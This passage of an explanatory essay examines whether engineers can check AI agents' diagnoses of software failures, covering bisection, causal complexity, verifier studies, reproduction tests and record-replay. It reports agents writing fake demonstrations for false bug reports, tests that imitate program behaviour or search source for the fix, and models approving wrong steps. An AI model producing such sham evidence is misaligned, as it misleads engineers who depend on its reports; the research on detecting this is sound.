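Now suppose that two changes must combine to cause the timeouts. There are 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 possible pairs. If the agent names changes 52 and 137, the engineer can check the pair with 4 tests, leaving the other 198 changes in place:

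- with neither change
- with only change 52
- with only change 137
- with both

The diagnosis predicts that only the version with both will fail. Finding the right pair by trying one at a time could take thousands of tests, so checking the diagnosis now looks far easier than finding it.

However, the engineer doesn't need to try every pair. They can add the changes in order and use bisection to find the point at which the service first fails. The change at that point must be the later member of the pair. The engineer can then keep that change in place and bisect the earlier changes to find its partner. Each stage takes at most 8 tests, so the whole search takes at most 16, which is again four times as many as checking takes.

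That search works only if the service can run with almost any selection of changes. But change 137 may call a function that change 120 introduced, so a version with 137 and not 120 won't start. The search also requires that the engineer suspects two changes are involved and that no third change hides their effect. When these conditions fail, the search takes more work, although the same 4 tests may still be enough to check the named pair.

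One test without change 137 can show that none of the other 199 changes would have been enough to cause the timeouts, but only if changes never cancel each other out. If change 52 slows the database and change 60 speeds it up again, the test will pass even though change 52 could cause timeouts alone. The team may discover this only when somebody later removes change 60. There are 2<sup>199</sup> combinations of the other 199 changes, or about 8 × 10<sup>59</sup>, which is too many to test. An engineer who knew which parts of the service affect one another could rule out most of them, but nobody knows this about an AI-built system.

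The agent is most valuable when the cause isn't on any list. Suppose the timeouts happen only to customers with more than 50 saved addresses. An engineer couldn't get this idea from bisecting the release, because nothing on the list of changes mentions addresses. It may take the agent hours of reading logs to find the idea, but the engineer can then test it in a few minutes by creating such a customer and placing an order.

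### The complexity of actual causation

The counts above use the but-for test. Computer scientists have also studied how hard it is to decide whether something is an actual cause. That decision can require holding other variables fixed, as in the earlier payment example.

A witness for a claim of actual causation consists of the variables to freeze and the new value for the suspected cause. Anyone with the equations can check a witness by working through the equations once. Finding one may be much harder, because with 30 other variables there are more than a billion choices of which to freeze. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single variable is a cause under the 2015 definition is NP-complete, which means it is in NP and at least as hard as any other question in NP. If P and NP differ, no method can answer it quickly in every case.

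When a cause consists of several variables, the definition also requires that no smaller selection of them is itself a cause. Checking this condition is in co-NP. Finding one smaller cause refutes it, but confirming it may require ruling out every smaller selection with every choice of frozen variables. An agent that blames changes 52 and 137 jointly can easily show that removing both makes a difference, but it may have much more trouble showing that neither is a cause by itself.

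The difficulty also depends on the definition of a cause. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) analyses the definition that Halpern and Pearl published in 2005. That definition lets other variables take values that they did not actually have. To prevent silly results, it also requires that the outcome still occur under every subset of those changes while the suspected cause is in place. Ten such variables have 1,024 subsets. A witness alone no longer makes the check quick, because the checker has to establish that the outcome occurs for all of them.

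| Version of the definition | One variable as the cause | Several variables as the cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | NP-complete if every variable has only two values, otherwise Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Doesn't arise, since a cause is always one variable |
| 2005 | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| 2015 | NP-complete | D₁ᴾ-complete |

Σ₂ᴾ, one level above NP, is the class of questions about whether some choice works against every possible reply, so checking a proposed choice can itself be hard. D₁ᴾ combines an NP question with a co-NP question, and D₂ᴾ does the same one level higher.

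These results describe how the work can grow in the worst case, but a model with five variables is easy to analyse under any version. More importantly, the results all assume that somebody already has the right variables and equations. If the agent supplies its own equations for the order service, the engineer can quickly check whether they imply its diagnosis. Checking whether they describe the service correctly is a separate and probably larger problem.

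### What models can check

Researchers have also measured whether language models check better than they solve. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 80 recent problems from mathematics competitions and asked three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, to write proofs. Human experts then spent over 500 hours marking each of the 1,860 steps in 200 of these proofs. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked sufficient support, or relied on an earlier mistake.

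Each of the three models then marked its own proofs. With only a few exceptions, the share of a problem's steps that a model marked as the experts did was higher than the share it had got right. Pandit and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that checkers may not need to be as capable as the models they check.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can match its own solving rate without detecting any mistakes. If 58% of the steps in a model's proof were correct, the model could mark every step as correct and agree with the experts 58% of the time. Any small ability to spot errors would then raise its checking accuracy above its solving rate.

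The main weakness of the 29 checkers in the study was that they approved too many steps. The worse ones marked nearly every step as correct. The published scores imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted about a fifth of the wrong steps, Claude Sonnet 4 more than half, and the older GPT-4.1 about 86%. These models are now out of date, but the spread shows how much the choice of checker can matter.

Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim in a proof but established it for only one input. The human marker noticed, but Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, accepted the step without mentioning the gap. An agent that traces one timeout to change 137 and then blames that change for every timeout makes the same mistake as Gemini.

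Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, tested a difference closer to the one between naming a cause and ruling out the others. They gave models lists of 15 words and simple rules, such as "contains a double letter". A model judged each word separately in one version and listed all the words that satisfied the rule in the other. A program could work out the right answers, so no other model had to mark the responses.

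The researchers scored both tasks with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises including wrong items and leaving out right ones. Across four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, scores rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing. These models answered without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 could reason before answering, its listing score rose from 0.67 to 0.98 and the gap between the two tasks nearly disappeared.

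Reasoning helped less reliably when the models wrote tests for programs, where no simple rule determined which programs were acceptable. Claude Opus 4.8 improved considerably, but was still better at judging programs than at writing tests that accepted the right ones. GPT-5.1 did not improve. Without reasoning, the Qwen models often wrote tests that checked for behaviour nobody had asked for, and on one benchmark these accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs. Discarding every set of tests that rejected a known correct program largely solved this, but also removed most of the sets.

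Omissions were also much harder to catch than wrong inclusions. When the researchers planted errors in answer lists, the models reviewing them detected wrong inclusions six to seven times as often as omissions. A reviewer can question a wrong word on the page, but to notice a missing word they have to think of it themselves, which is what the author failed to do. Similarly, an engineer can question the agent's claim about change 137, but will find it harder to notice that the agent never considered the test machines.

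A different gap appears when models recall facts. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught models invented facts and found that the models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. After the researchers replaced a fact with a new one, the models gave the new answer but often still accepted the old one. A checker that relies on its memory of an earlier version of a program could similarly approve a diagnosis that used to be right.

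### From mathematics to diagnosis

A written proof should contain everything a reader needs to check it, but a diagnosis refers to events in a machine, and the agent's account of those events may be wrong or incomplete. Every step of the agent's reasoning about change 137 could be valid even if the log it relied on came from a different test run. A checker that reads only the agent's explanation will miss this, even if it is good at finding mistakes in proofs.

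The engineer, however, can remove change 137 and see whether the timeouts stop, which doesn't require following the agent's reasoning. The checkers in Hard2Verify could not run such a test and had to judge whether each step was justified. The tendency of models to approve bad proofs is therefore a strong reason to worry about checkers that only read diagnoses, but a much weaker one when checkers can run the system.

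Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, so it can be used to predict which parts of diagnosis AI will master. Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good answer is, checking an answer takes seconds, many answers can be checked at once, the check closely tracks quality, and the check can rank answers instead of only passing or failing them.

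Getting the order service's tests to pass has most of these properties, but establishing what causes the timeouts has fewer, because the failure is intermittent and engineers may disagree about which contributing factor is the root cause. If Wei is right, training will teach agents to remove symptoms sooner than it teaches them to explain those symptoms. The law is only a rule of thumb, though, and researchers can make explanations easier to score by planting faults whose effects they have traced.

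Wei also observes that people can make checking easier by preparing for it. Reading code to see whether it is correct is tedious, but a good set of tests can quickly check any number of attempts. A team could likewise keep full records of its test runs and make it possible to build the order service with any given change left out. Both would take time and storage on every release, including the many that never fail. But the engineer could then check the claim about change 137 in an afternoon, knowing only enough about the service to choose a test that could prove the agent wrong.

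## How well a checker must understand the system

Choosing a test that could prove the agent wrong may be the hard part. To choose well, the engineer has to know what else could have caused the timeouts, and nobody on the team has a working understanding of the order service. A sceptic could therefore argue that judging a diagnosis takes the same understanding as producing it, even if the engineer runs only a few tests.

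### The argument from rivals

The sceptic's best argument is about evidence. An observation supports a diagnosis only if it would be less likely under some rival diagnosis. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, gives the exact relationship:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the observation if the diagnosis is true ÷ its probability if the rival is true)

Suppose the engineer finds far more database reads in runs that timed out than in runs that passed. The chance of seeing these extra reads is 90% if the agent is right about change 137, and 10% if the cause is a slow network, the only other explanation the engineer can think of. If the two explanations seemed equally likely before, the odds are now 9 to 1 that the agent is right, so the engineer is 90% sure of it.

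A colleague knows that the test machines sometimes restart mid-run, which empties the cache. Restarts would also produce the extra reads 90% of the time. If all three explanations start out equally likely, seeing the extra reads puts the agent's diagnosis and the restarts at 47% each, and the slow network at 5%. The colleague would now check when the machines restarted, which the engineer would see no reason to do.

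The engineer read the logs and did the arithmetic correctly. But the extra reads could not distinguish the agent's diagnosis from the most serious rival explanation, and only someone who had thought of that explanation could notice this. The agent also had to think of restarts before it could rule them out. If people have to think of every serious rival explanation before they can rule it out, a checker needs to know whatever a good diagnoser needs to know.

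The argument is weaker when the checker only wants to catch mistakes. The agent's diagnosis implies that the eviction function ran in every run that timed out. If a complete log shows a timeout in a run where the function never ran, the engineer can conclude that the diagnosis is wrong about that run without thinking of a rival diagnosis. Rivals matter when a diagnosis passes a test and the engineer has to decide how strongly the result supports it.

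The agent could also supply the rival explanations. *JustDiag!* (2026) presents a tool that shows the evidence, the alternatives and the remaining uncertainty along with its diagnosis. An engineer who would never have thought of restarts may find them easy to check once they are listed. But an agent can list only the explanations it generates, and Chen and colleagues found that models reviewing a list detect omissions far less often than wrong entries.

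Some experiments also provide evidence against explanations that nobody has listed. If removing only change 137 makes the same run pass, then neither a restart nor a slow network was enough to make it fail.

### A lost cache that looked like a capacity shortage

On 17 March 2026, at the software engineering conference QCon London, Alex Palcuie described a real case of a missing rival. Palcuie is an engineer on the team that keeps Claude running. The case involved a different kind of cache from the order service's. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token it processes, it computes numbers called keys and values, which it needs again for later tokens. These numbers don't change, so the servers save them in a key-value cache. If the servers lose this cache, they suddenly have to process many prompts again from the beginning.

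In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie describes a graph on which requests roughly double when errors appear, and both later fall together. Every time Palcuie asked Claude what had happened, it answered that request volume had increased and said the solution was to add servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times.

The graph fits both explanations. Palcuie could tell that Claude's was wrong because he knew how the cache works and had seen the same kind of outage many times in the past year. He thinks a new team member would have believed the capacity explanation immediately. A note in Claude's standing instructions can prevent this mistake, but Palcuie expects Claude to keep confusing correlation with causation elsewhere.

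This case supports the sceptic only in part. Palcuie needed knowledge that was not on the graph, but far less than a full understanding of how Anthropic serves its models. Someone who knew only that a lost cache makes servers repeat old work could have checked whether users had really sent more prompts.

In another of Palcuie's stories, Claude supplied the rival explanation. On New Year's Eve, requests to Claude Opus 4.5 began to fail, and within seconds Claude traced the errors to a fault in the code that processes images. It then noticed that the failing requests it examined each contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts had begun sending such requests that evening, and they belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 accounts that someone had created at nine a minute. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have reported an ordinary bug without calling the team that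 handles account abuse. He hadn't thought of fraud, but he could easily judge the idea from the account records.

Palcuie also uses Claude to write postmortems, the reports engineers produce after an outage. He calls the result a readable and convincing "80% story", but says Claude is "really bad at root causes". It tends to settle on one cause when many factors contributed. It also lacks the system's history, such as why a team never tested its backup database. His team now tells Claude to leave a note for a human wherever it is uncertain, which helps only with the gaps Claude notices. The report does not become official until people have resolved every note.

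Palcuie's account is one engineer's experience with the models of early 2026, although an Anthropic employee has little reason to exaggerate Claude's failures. Anthropic also uses Claude as the first responder when its software fails to build or deploy. According to Anthropic's *Claude on call*, that agent has a memory of its past actions, which might in time replace some of the experience Palcuie relied on.

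### Whether people recognise a fault when they see it

If checking were easy, a programmer who looked at the faulty line would quickly see what was wrong with it. Parnin and Orso tested this on graduate students in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011). The students had to fix one fault in a Tetris game and another in a program that reads XML, a common file format. Some had a tool that ranked lines of code by how suspicious they were, based on which lines ran in failing and passing tests.

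Ten students in the main experiment clicked on the faulty line in the tool's list. Only one then stopped using the tool, and the other nine kept using it for another ten minutes on average. Parnin and Orso concluded that seeing the faulty line was not enough to understand the problem.

The result doesn't transfer directly to AI diagnoses, because the tool didn't identify the faulty line or explain the fault, and many of the students said they wanted an explanation. Parnin and Orso list the students' unfamiliarity with the code as a limitation, but the owners of an AI-built system are in much the same position.

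Some students who worked without the tool stopped the failure but left the fault in place. In the Tetris game, square blocks rose when the player rotated them, because the program stored the wrong number of orientations for a square. Quite a few students changed the code that calculates rotations instead of correcting that number. They could see that the block now behaved properly, but they couldn't tell from this whether they had found the cause.

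In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, to judge whether AI-written assertions were correct. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a result breaks some rule. The programmers saw each assertion with the short function it was written for and that function's documentation.

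The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 in both cases. If the engineer judged diagnoses this well, and the agent was right 60% of the time, an accepted diagnosis would be right about 68% of the time, only a little better than the 60% without checking.

AI-written comments explaining the assertions didn't help programmers overall. Some comments were exact, but others left out part of what the assertion checked. Programmers who saw incomplete comments were less accurate than those who saw exact ones, and more confident than those who saw no comment. Programmers' experience did not predict their accuracy.

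For one function, which returns the items that two lists have in common, 92% of programmers recognised the correct assertion as correct, but only 10% recognised the incorrect one as incorrect. The incorrect assertion mishandled repeated items. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion raises an error. Running that one example on a computer could reveal the mistake without anyone having to understand the code.

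Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten people to think aloud while judging five of the functions. They did best when they could compare the assertion with the documentation one condition at a time. When they relied on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases. One of them said, "I can't think of how I'm not right." An engineer checking a diagnosis is in the same position if they can't think of a rival explanation.

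These results suggest that checking isn't easy, but they don't show that deeper understanding would solve the problem. Everything the programmers needed was on the screen, and the functions were short. Many programmers apparently didn't look for a case that would break the assertion. Those who wrongly accepted an assertion took 97 seconds on average, while those who correctly rejected one took 123.

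A partly wrong diagnosis can still be useful. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) presents a tool that diagnoses faults in transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The researchers asked 21 people to select the right repair for each of four real faults, two with the tool's diagnosis and two without it. For three of the four faults, the tool had found the right general category but named the wrong root cause.

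On those three faults, people selected the right repair in 16 of 30 attempts without the diagnosis and 26 of 33 with it. Their confidence also rose. The diagnosis's correct category seems to have helped more than its wrong root cause hurt. However, participants only had to select a repair, not devise one, and nobody asked them whether the diagnosis was correct. Selecting the right repair doesn't show that they noticed the error.

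People's opinions of AI explanations are even weaker evidence of accuracy. In *Explaining GitHub Actions Failures with Large Language Models* (2025), developers agreed in over 80% of their ratings that explanations of failed builds were correct, but people who accept half of all wrong answers would probably rate bad explanations highly. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), 12 people saw the true root cause before rating AI explanations of it. This makes their ratings more reliable, but an engineer with a new failure has no known answer to compare with.

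Beginners sometimes accept an explanation even though they know they can't judge it. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) studied novices debugging machine-learning code with an agreeable chatbot, and one participant said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot". *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes software students who had let AI write so much of their projects that they no longer understood the code, and then depended on AI even more to fix it. One student recalled a model that kept explaining what might be wrong and applying fixes, and was "wrong every time". The student could tell that the fixes had failed but couldn't find the flaw in the explanations.

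### Reasoning failures that a shallow checker can catch

A checker that knows little about a system may still notice that an agent's reasoning is bad. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much such a checker can notice. It reports 48,000 simulated diagnoses using 300 faults in two demonstration applications. In each diagnosis, a model received a set of alerts and had access to a map of how the parts of the application depend on one another. It then proposed three possible causes, each with a path by which the fault could have spread.

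The six openly available models did badly. The most accurate included the right location and type of fault among its three proposals in at most 36% of cases on the smaller application and 9% on the larger one. These rates are out of date because the models were far behind the best of late 2026, but the researchers' list of 16 kinds of reasoning failure is still useful. They then used GPT-5 to look for these failures in 3,073 of the investigations.

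They group the failures by whether they concern general reasoning, knowledge of diagnosis or the agent's procedure. For a checker, it is more useful to group them by what it takes to notice them:

| What the checker needs | Failures it could notice |
|---|---|
| The alerts, tool results and dependency map | Inventing evidence; getting events in the wrong order; claiming a causal link that nothing supports; treating an assumed result as real; arithmetic errors |
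| A full transcript of the agent's reasoning | Contradicting itself; committing a logical fallacy; speculating at length; repeating itself without progress; keeping a claim after evidence against it |
| Knowledge of the components and of how to diagnose them | Misreading a measurement; blaming the part that shows the symptom; blaming one copy of a service without evidence specific to it; choosing evidence arbitrarily; relying on weak evidence |
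| Knowledge of the plausible rivals | Settling on one hypothesis too early and neglecting the others |

A shallow checker could catch many of the failures in the first two rows, and a simple program could catch some of them. Riddell and colleagues recommend automatically checking the order of events, whether the evidence is sufficient, and whether the diagnosis agrees with the dependency map. Sufficiency is the hardest to automate because it depends on what else could explain the same alerts.

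Four failures were the clearest predictors of a wrong answer: repeating steps without progress, keeping a claim despite evidence against it, settling on one hypothesis too early, and choosing evidence arbitrarily. When any of these was present, the model was at least 45% less likely to be right. A checker can spot the first of these, and often the second, from the transcript alone. To spot the last two, the checker has to know which hypotheses or evidence the model should have considered.

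These are only associations. A difficult fault could make a model both repeat itself and answer wrongly, so stopping the repetition might not help. Relying on weak evidence was associated with right answers, but the researchers attribute this to the requirement to give three proposals. A model could name the right cause first and then invent weak support for two more.

The study also shows that passing a shallow check is weak evidence that a diagnosis is correct. On the larger application, when the models could investigate step by step, Llama 3.3 offered at least one path that was possible according to the map in 73% of cases, but included the right location and type of fault in only 1.7%. A much smaller model, Qwen 3 (4B), offered a possible path in 8% of cases and the right location and type of fault in 8.3%. A checker that only compared paths with the map would have preferred Llama 3.3,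 even though it found the right fault less often.

### What the engineer can check

The knowledge that a check requires depends on what it is supposed to establish.

| Knowledge needed | Questions about change 137 | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| How to read timestamps, logs and a list of which parts call which | Did the removal happen before the timeout? Do the log entries the agent cites exist? Does the service read from this database at all? | Something else could have happened at the same time |
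| How one function or one connection works | Does removing an entry force a new read? Can these reads delay an order by ten seconds? | A part the engineer hasn't studied could be responsible |
| How the whole service works | Could anything else have caused these timeouts? Does the fix break anything? | The engineer's picture of the service could be incomplete |

Checks of timestamps and logs are worth doing because they take so little effort. In *Causely* (2026), a benchmark by a company that sells diagnostic software, researchers asked OpenAI's Codex for the root cause of an incident that had never happened. Codex blamed connection errors in an online shop's checkout on a restart of the product catalogue 74 minutes earlier. Anyone who compared the times would have had reason to doubt this, even without knowing how the shop worked. But this kind of check won't narrow down the causes of the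 order service's timeouts much, because all 200 changes came before them.

A diagnoser can make its evidence easy to look up. *Log-Insight* (2026) describes a tool that reports how often each clue appears in the logs of failed and successful requests. One such clue is the address of a machine, which appears in 15.3% of error logs. Engineers can confirm these figures in under 30 seconds and so know that the tool did not invent the pattern, but they still have to work out whether the machine caused the errors or only received requests that would have failed anyway.

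Checking a claim about the mechanism requires more knowledge, but only of the parts involved. The engineer can learn how the eviction function works without learning how the service calculates tax. The results of Kaufman and colleagues suggest that reading even a short function won't be reliable enough. The engineer would do better to write down what each step should produce and compare that with a real run, which gives definite conditions to check one at a time.

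The engineer can also limit the damage from a wrong diagnosis even when they can't tell that it's wrong. The on-call engineers who tried the diagnosis tool in *ARGUS* (2026) check each command it proposes before running it. The study covered only six engineers from one team, but the habit is sensible, because someone may know that restarting a test machine is harmless without knowing whether it will help.

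The sceptic is right that checking a claim about the whole service requires understanding the whole service. An engineer who doesn't know what else could delay an order can't confirm that nothing else did, and a list of other possible causes from the agent helps only if it is complete. The engineer can instead accept a narrower claim, such as "Change 137 caused the timeouts in these 30 runs". Checking that claim requires good records of those runs or a way to reproduce the timeouts, but not an understanding of the whole order service.

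## Reproducing the failure

Reproducing a failure means making it happen again under known conditions. Suppose the engineer runs the order service on a laptop, sends it a particular series of orders, and one of them times out. The engineer then knows that the timeouts are real and don't depend on the test machines. But the same order might time out because of change 137, change 52 or a badly organised database, so the reproduction alone doesn't favour any of these diagnoses.

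Reproducing a failure may not show which part of the code caused it. *ReProAgent* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in Django, a popular framework for building websites. A Django message has a field for extra tags. If someone left the field as an empty piece of text, then saved the message and loaded it again, the field came back with no value. The paper's agent wrote a test that creates such a message, saves it, loads it, and checks that the empty text is still there. When the test fails, it proves that Django loses the text, but not whether the saving code or the loading code is at fault.

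### Why a failing test is a good witness

A short failing test lets people confirm a failure without trusting whoever wrote the test. They only need to understand what the test does, agree on what should happen, and run it.

Reproducing failures has helped Firefox's developers check AI-written bug reports. Until early 2026, AI-written security reports had a poor reputation among open-source projects because anyone could easily generate a plausible report, but developers needed a lot of time to disprove it. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* says Anthropic's reports were different because they came with minimal test cases that Mozilla's security team could quickly run. Mozilla then built its own system, in which models write and run a test for each bug they suspect. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits such tests with separating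 real bugs from "unreproducible speculation". Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

Someone other than its author has to run the test. In *AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026), two coding agents examined 192 bug reports about large programs such as Firefox and Chromium. Half of the reports were false. The agents had to write a test that demonstrated each bug or say that they couldn't. Claude Code offered a supposed demonstration for 96% of the false reports, and Codex for 85%. About half of their tests for the real bugs were invalid too. Some of these invalid tests only imitated the program's behaviour without running it, while others crashed for unrelated reasons.

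AnyPoC adds a checker that reruns the test in a fresh workspace without seeing the test author's reasoning. With this and some other safeguards, the same models rejected 85% and 96% of the false reports. Half of those reports came from ones that AnyPoC had already rejected, which favors it, but it did about as well on reports from other sources. It also gave up on 28 and 33 of the 96 real bugs, compared with 2 and 9 for the agents working alone.

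### How a failing test can mislead

A test may fail for a reason unrelated to the bug it is meant to reproduce. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to reproduce a bug in ripgrep, a text search tool. The agent wrote a test that checked for line numbers in the output without turning on the option that displays them, so the test would have failed even if ripgrep had worked correctly.

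A test can also contain its author's misunderstanding, as with the shop's ten-second reservations. If an agent decides that an order should never read the database twice, its test may fail reliably on anyone's computer, but the shop never asked for that rule. *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) sorts 435 unsuccessful reproduction tests by what went wrong. In some cases the agent had misread the requirements, but more often it produced no usable test or set one up incorrectly. The tests came from two small, older models, so the proportions may have changed.

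Rerunning a test won't reveal this kind of misunderstanding. Someone has to compare the test's expected result with what the shop wants. That should be easier than judging the whole diagnosis, because the expected result in a short test usually takes up only a line or two. But programmers in a study by Kaufman and colleagues rejected only about half of the incorrect assertions they read, so the engineer should work through an example with actual numbers.

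Other tests leave out a condition necessary for the failure. One bug in Multi-SWT-Bench concerned Day.js, a library that describes dates in phrases such as "3 days ago". The bug report gave the date and the expected phrase, but the failure also depended on the current time and certain plugins. A test without those conditions could pass, and the developers might wrongly conclude that the bug didn't exist.

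The missing condition may be something the agent left on the machine. *BenchMeUp* (2026) presents a system that uses agents to prepare programs for software experiments and then repeats their work in a clean environment. In 108 of 198 cases, a step that had worked for the agent failed in the clean environment, most often because it relied on something the agent had installed or left behind. Running a test in a clean environment exposes such problems, but it may also remove the condition that mattered in production. For example, the order service's cache might take days to fill, and a fresh copy of the service would start with an empty cache.

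Researchers catch many bad tests by requiring that a test fail on the faulty program and pass once the developers have fixed it. The ripgrep test didn't meet this requirement because it still failed after the fix. The engineer can't use this method on the order service yet because nobody knows the right fix. In *Echo* (Fei, Pan and Sarro, 2026), the agent writes a possible fix and checks the test against that. This can expose a test that fails for an unrelated reason, but if the agent has misread the requirements, its fix may pass its test even though both are wrong.

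A test can even meet the requirement without running the faulty code, for instance by searching the program's source for the text of the fix. *DDBench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in systems that run on several machines, includes a scan for tests like this.

### How often agents can write one

Multi-SWT-Bench measures how well coding agents reproduce failures. It covers eight programming languages, while earlier benchmarks of this skill covered one each, and contains 1,963 issues from 51 real projects. The agent receives a written issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write tests, whereas most benchmarks of coding agents ask for a fix. The researchers then run those tests on the code before and after the developers' fix. An agent succeeds if at least one of its tests fails before the fix and passes after it, and none fails after it.

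Kusama and colleagues tried 12 combinations of agent and model on 340 of the issues. Four of them show the range:

| Agent and model | At least one test fails on the old code | At least one such test passes after the fix | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 89% | 79% | 65% |
| MOpenHands with Claude Sonnet 5 | 85% | 69% | 58% |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 84% | 69% | 56% |
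| MSWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 26% | 14% | 12% |

The best combination succeeded on 82.5% of the Python issues but only 52.5% of the C++ ones, so results from Python alone are too optimistic. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, a much smaller model, and reached 70.3% on SWT-Bench Verified, an earlier benchmark with only Python projects.

The success rates slightly understate how often the agents reproduced the problem. In one project, an agent wrote four tests that all passed after the fix, but adding them changed the combined output that an existing test checked. That test then failed, so the attempt counted as unsuccessful.

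How often a failing test captures the real bug matters more to the engineer. In 79 of the 89 cases (about 89%) where Claude Opus 5 produced a failing test, the developers' fix made at least one such test pass. That is encouraging, but the researchers could identify the other 11% only because they already had the fix. If the agent can't produce a failing test, that is weak evidence against its diagnosis, because even the best combination failed on about a third of genuine issues.

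Failures deep inside a program are harder to reproduce. *WitnessGym* (Qi, Xu et al., 2026) planted 1,300 bugs in Java projects and told agents the type and location of each. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, demonstrated 69% of the bugs it tried. For bugs that reversed a condition in the code, its success rate was 80% when the original test passed through at most 40 functions and 52% when the test passed through more than 120. The agent had a list of those functions either way, but still had to work out how to bring the program into the right state.

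### Failures that happen only sometimes

Kusama and colleagues left out issues whose tests gave unreliable results, so their benchmark wouldn't include anything like the order service's occasional timeouts.

If each run has a 5% chance of timing out, the chance that n runs all pass is 0.95<sup>n</sup>, provided that one run doesn't affect another. The engineer has a 60% chance of seeing no timeouts in 10 runs, and a 36% chance in 20. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one timeout, the engineer needs at least 59 runs, since 0.95<sup>59</sup> is about 0.048. A 99% chance takes 90 runs.

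The calculation assumes that the engineer's runs fail as often as the original ones. If 5% of runs time out because one test machine in 20 is faulty and every run on it fails, the engineer could run the tests on a laptop forever without seeing a timeout. If the laptop has a larger cache that lowers the failure rate to 1%, there is about a 55% chance that 59 runs will all pass. A series of passes is therefore poor evidence that the original report was wrong, unless the engineer has matched the original conditions.

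The engineer can save time by making the failure more common. A smaller cache would force the eviction function to run more often, and sending many orders at once would put more load on the database. If half of all runs timed out, 5 runs would be enough for a 95% chance of seeing a timeout. Some of Mozilla's tests change timing for the same reason. One bug appeared only if two events happened within a very short interval, so the test sent Firefox thousands of security-certificate fingerprints to slow down a copying step and lengthen the interval. However, changes like these can create a new failure, since almost any service will time out if its cache holds only ten entries.

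Outside services may not answer the same way twice, so a test can replace them with a simple imitation that always gives the same reply. *AgentBug-Smith* (Cheng, Rahardja et al., 2026), which reproduces bugs in the software surrounding AI agents, allows tests to imitate a language model or a network service but not the code under test. An imitation can still remove the cause of a failure by accident. For example, if the engineer replaces the order service's database with one that always answers immediately, extra reads will never make an order time out.

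Language models are another source of randomness. They normally choose each word partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how large a role chance plays. At temperature zero, a model should always choose the most likely word, but in practice its answers can still vary. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave a team of AI agents the same recorded history three times at temperature zero and got three different unsupported answers.

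### What counts as the same failure

When a run does time out, the engineer has to decide whether it is the same failure as before. Take the earlier example in which 50 of 1,000 runs timed out, 30 because of change 137 and 20 because of a slow network. Suppose that the 30 orders were all waiting for repeated database reads when they timed out. The engineer could then use any of these definitions:

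| A run reproduces the failure if | Matching runs in 1,000 | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| An order times out | 50 | 59 |
| An order times out while waiting for repeated database reads | 30 | 99 |
| The same order times out while waiting for the same reads as in one particular run | 1 | 2,995 |

An engineer who defines the failure too loosely might reproduce a network timeout instead and spend the day investigating the wrong problem. If the definition is too strict, they might never reproduce anything and come to doubt a correct report.

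The middle definition seems best here because it depends on what the order was waiting for, which the engineer can look up. It also leaves open why the reads happened. If the engineer counted only "timeouts caused by change 137", they would have to accept the diagnosis before they could recognise a reproduction, so the reproduction could not help test it.

Luan and colleagues define reproduction fairly strictly for teams of AI agents. A second run that fails in the same general way as the first doesn't count if the details differ. In one case, Wikipedia answered a request normally in the original run but refused it in the second, which usually means it has received too many requests. Deciding whether two failures match takes judgement. The researchers had a language model decide, then rechecked 72 of its decisions and confirmed five mistakes. In all five, the model had labelled a reproduction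 as a different failure.

### Recording a run and replaying it

Instead of waiting for another timeout, the engineer can record runs as they happen and replay one that failed. The method relies on the fact that a program mostly does the same thing if it starts in the same state and receives the same information. For the order service, it works like this:

1. The recorder saves the starting state, including the version of the code, the settings and the contents of the cache.
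2. During the run, it saves everything that reaches the service from outside, such as orders, database replies, clock readings and random numbers, along with the sequence in which they arrived.
3. After a failure, the engineer restarts the service from the saved state.
4. Whenever the service requests something from outside, the recorder compares the request with the one it saved at that point. If they match, it returns the saved reply without contacting the database. If they don't, it stops, because the new run has departed from the original.
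5. The replay continues to the end, or to a point where the engineer wants the service to run normally again.

SymTrace, a tool by Luan and colleagues, helps reproduce failures in teams of AI agents by saving every exchange with a language model or an outside tool. During a replay, each agent receives the model's original responses, so the model's randomness has no effect until the replay ends. This method reproduced the original failure in 81% of runs, compared with 68% when starting again.

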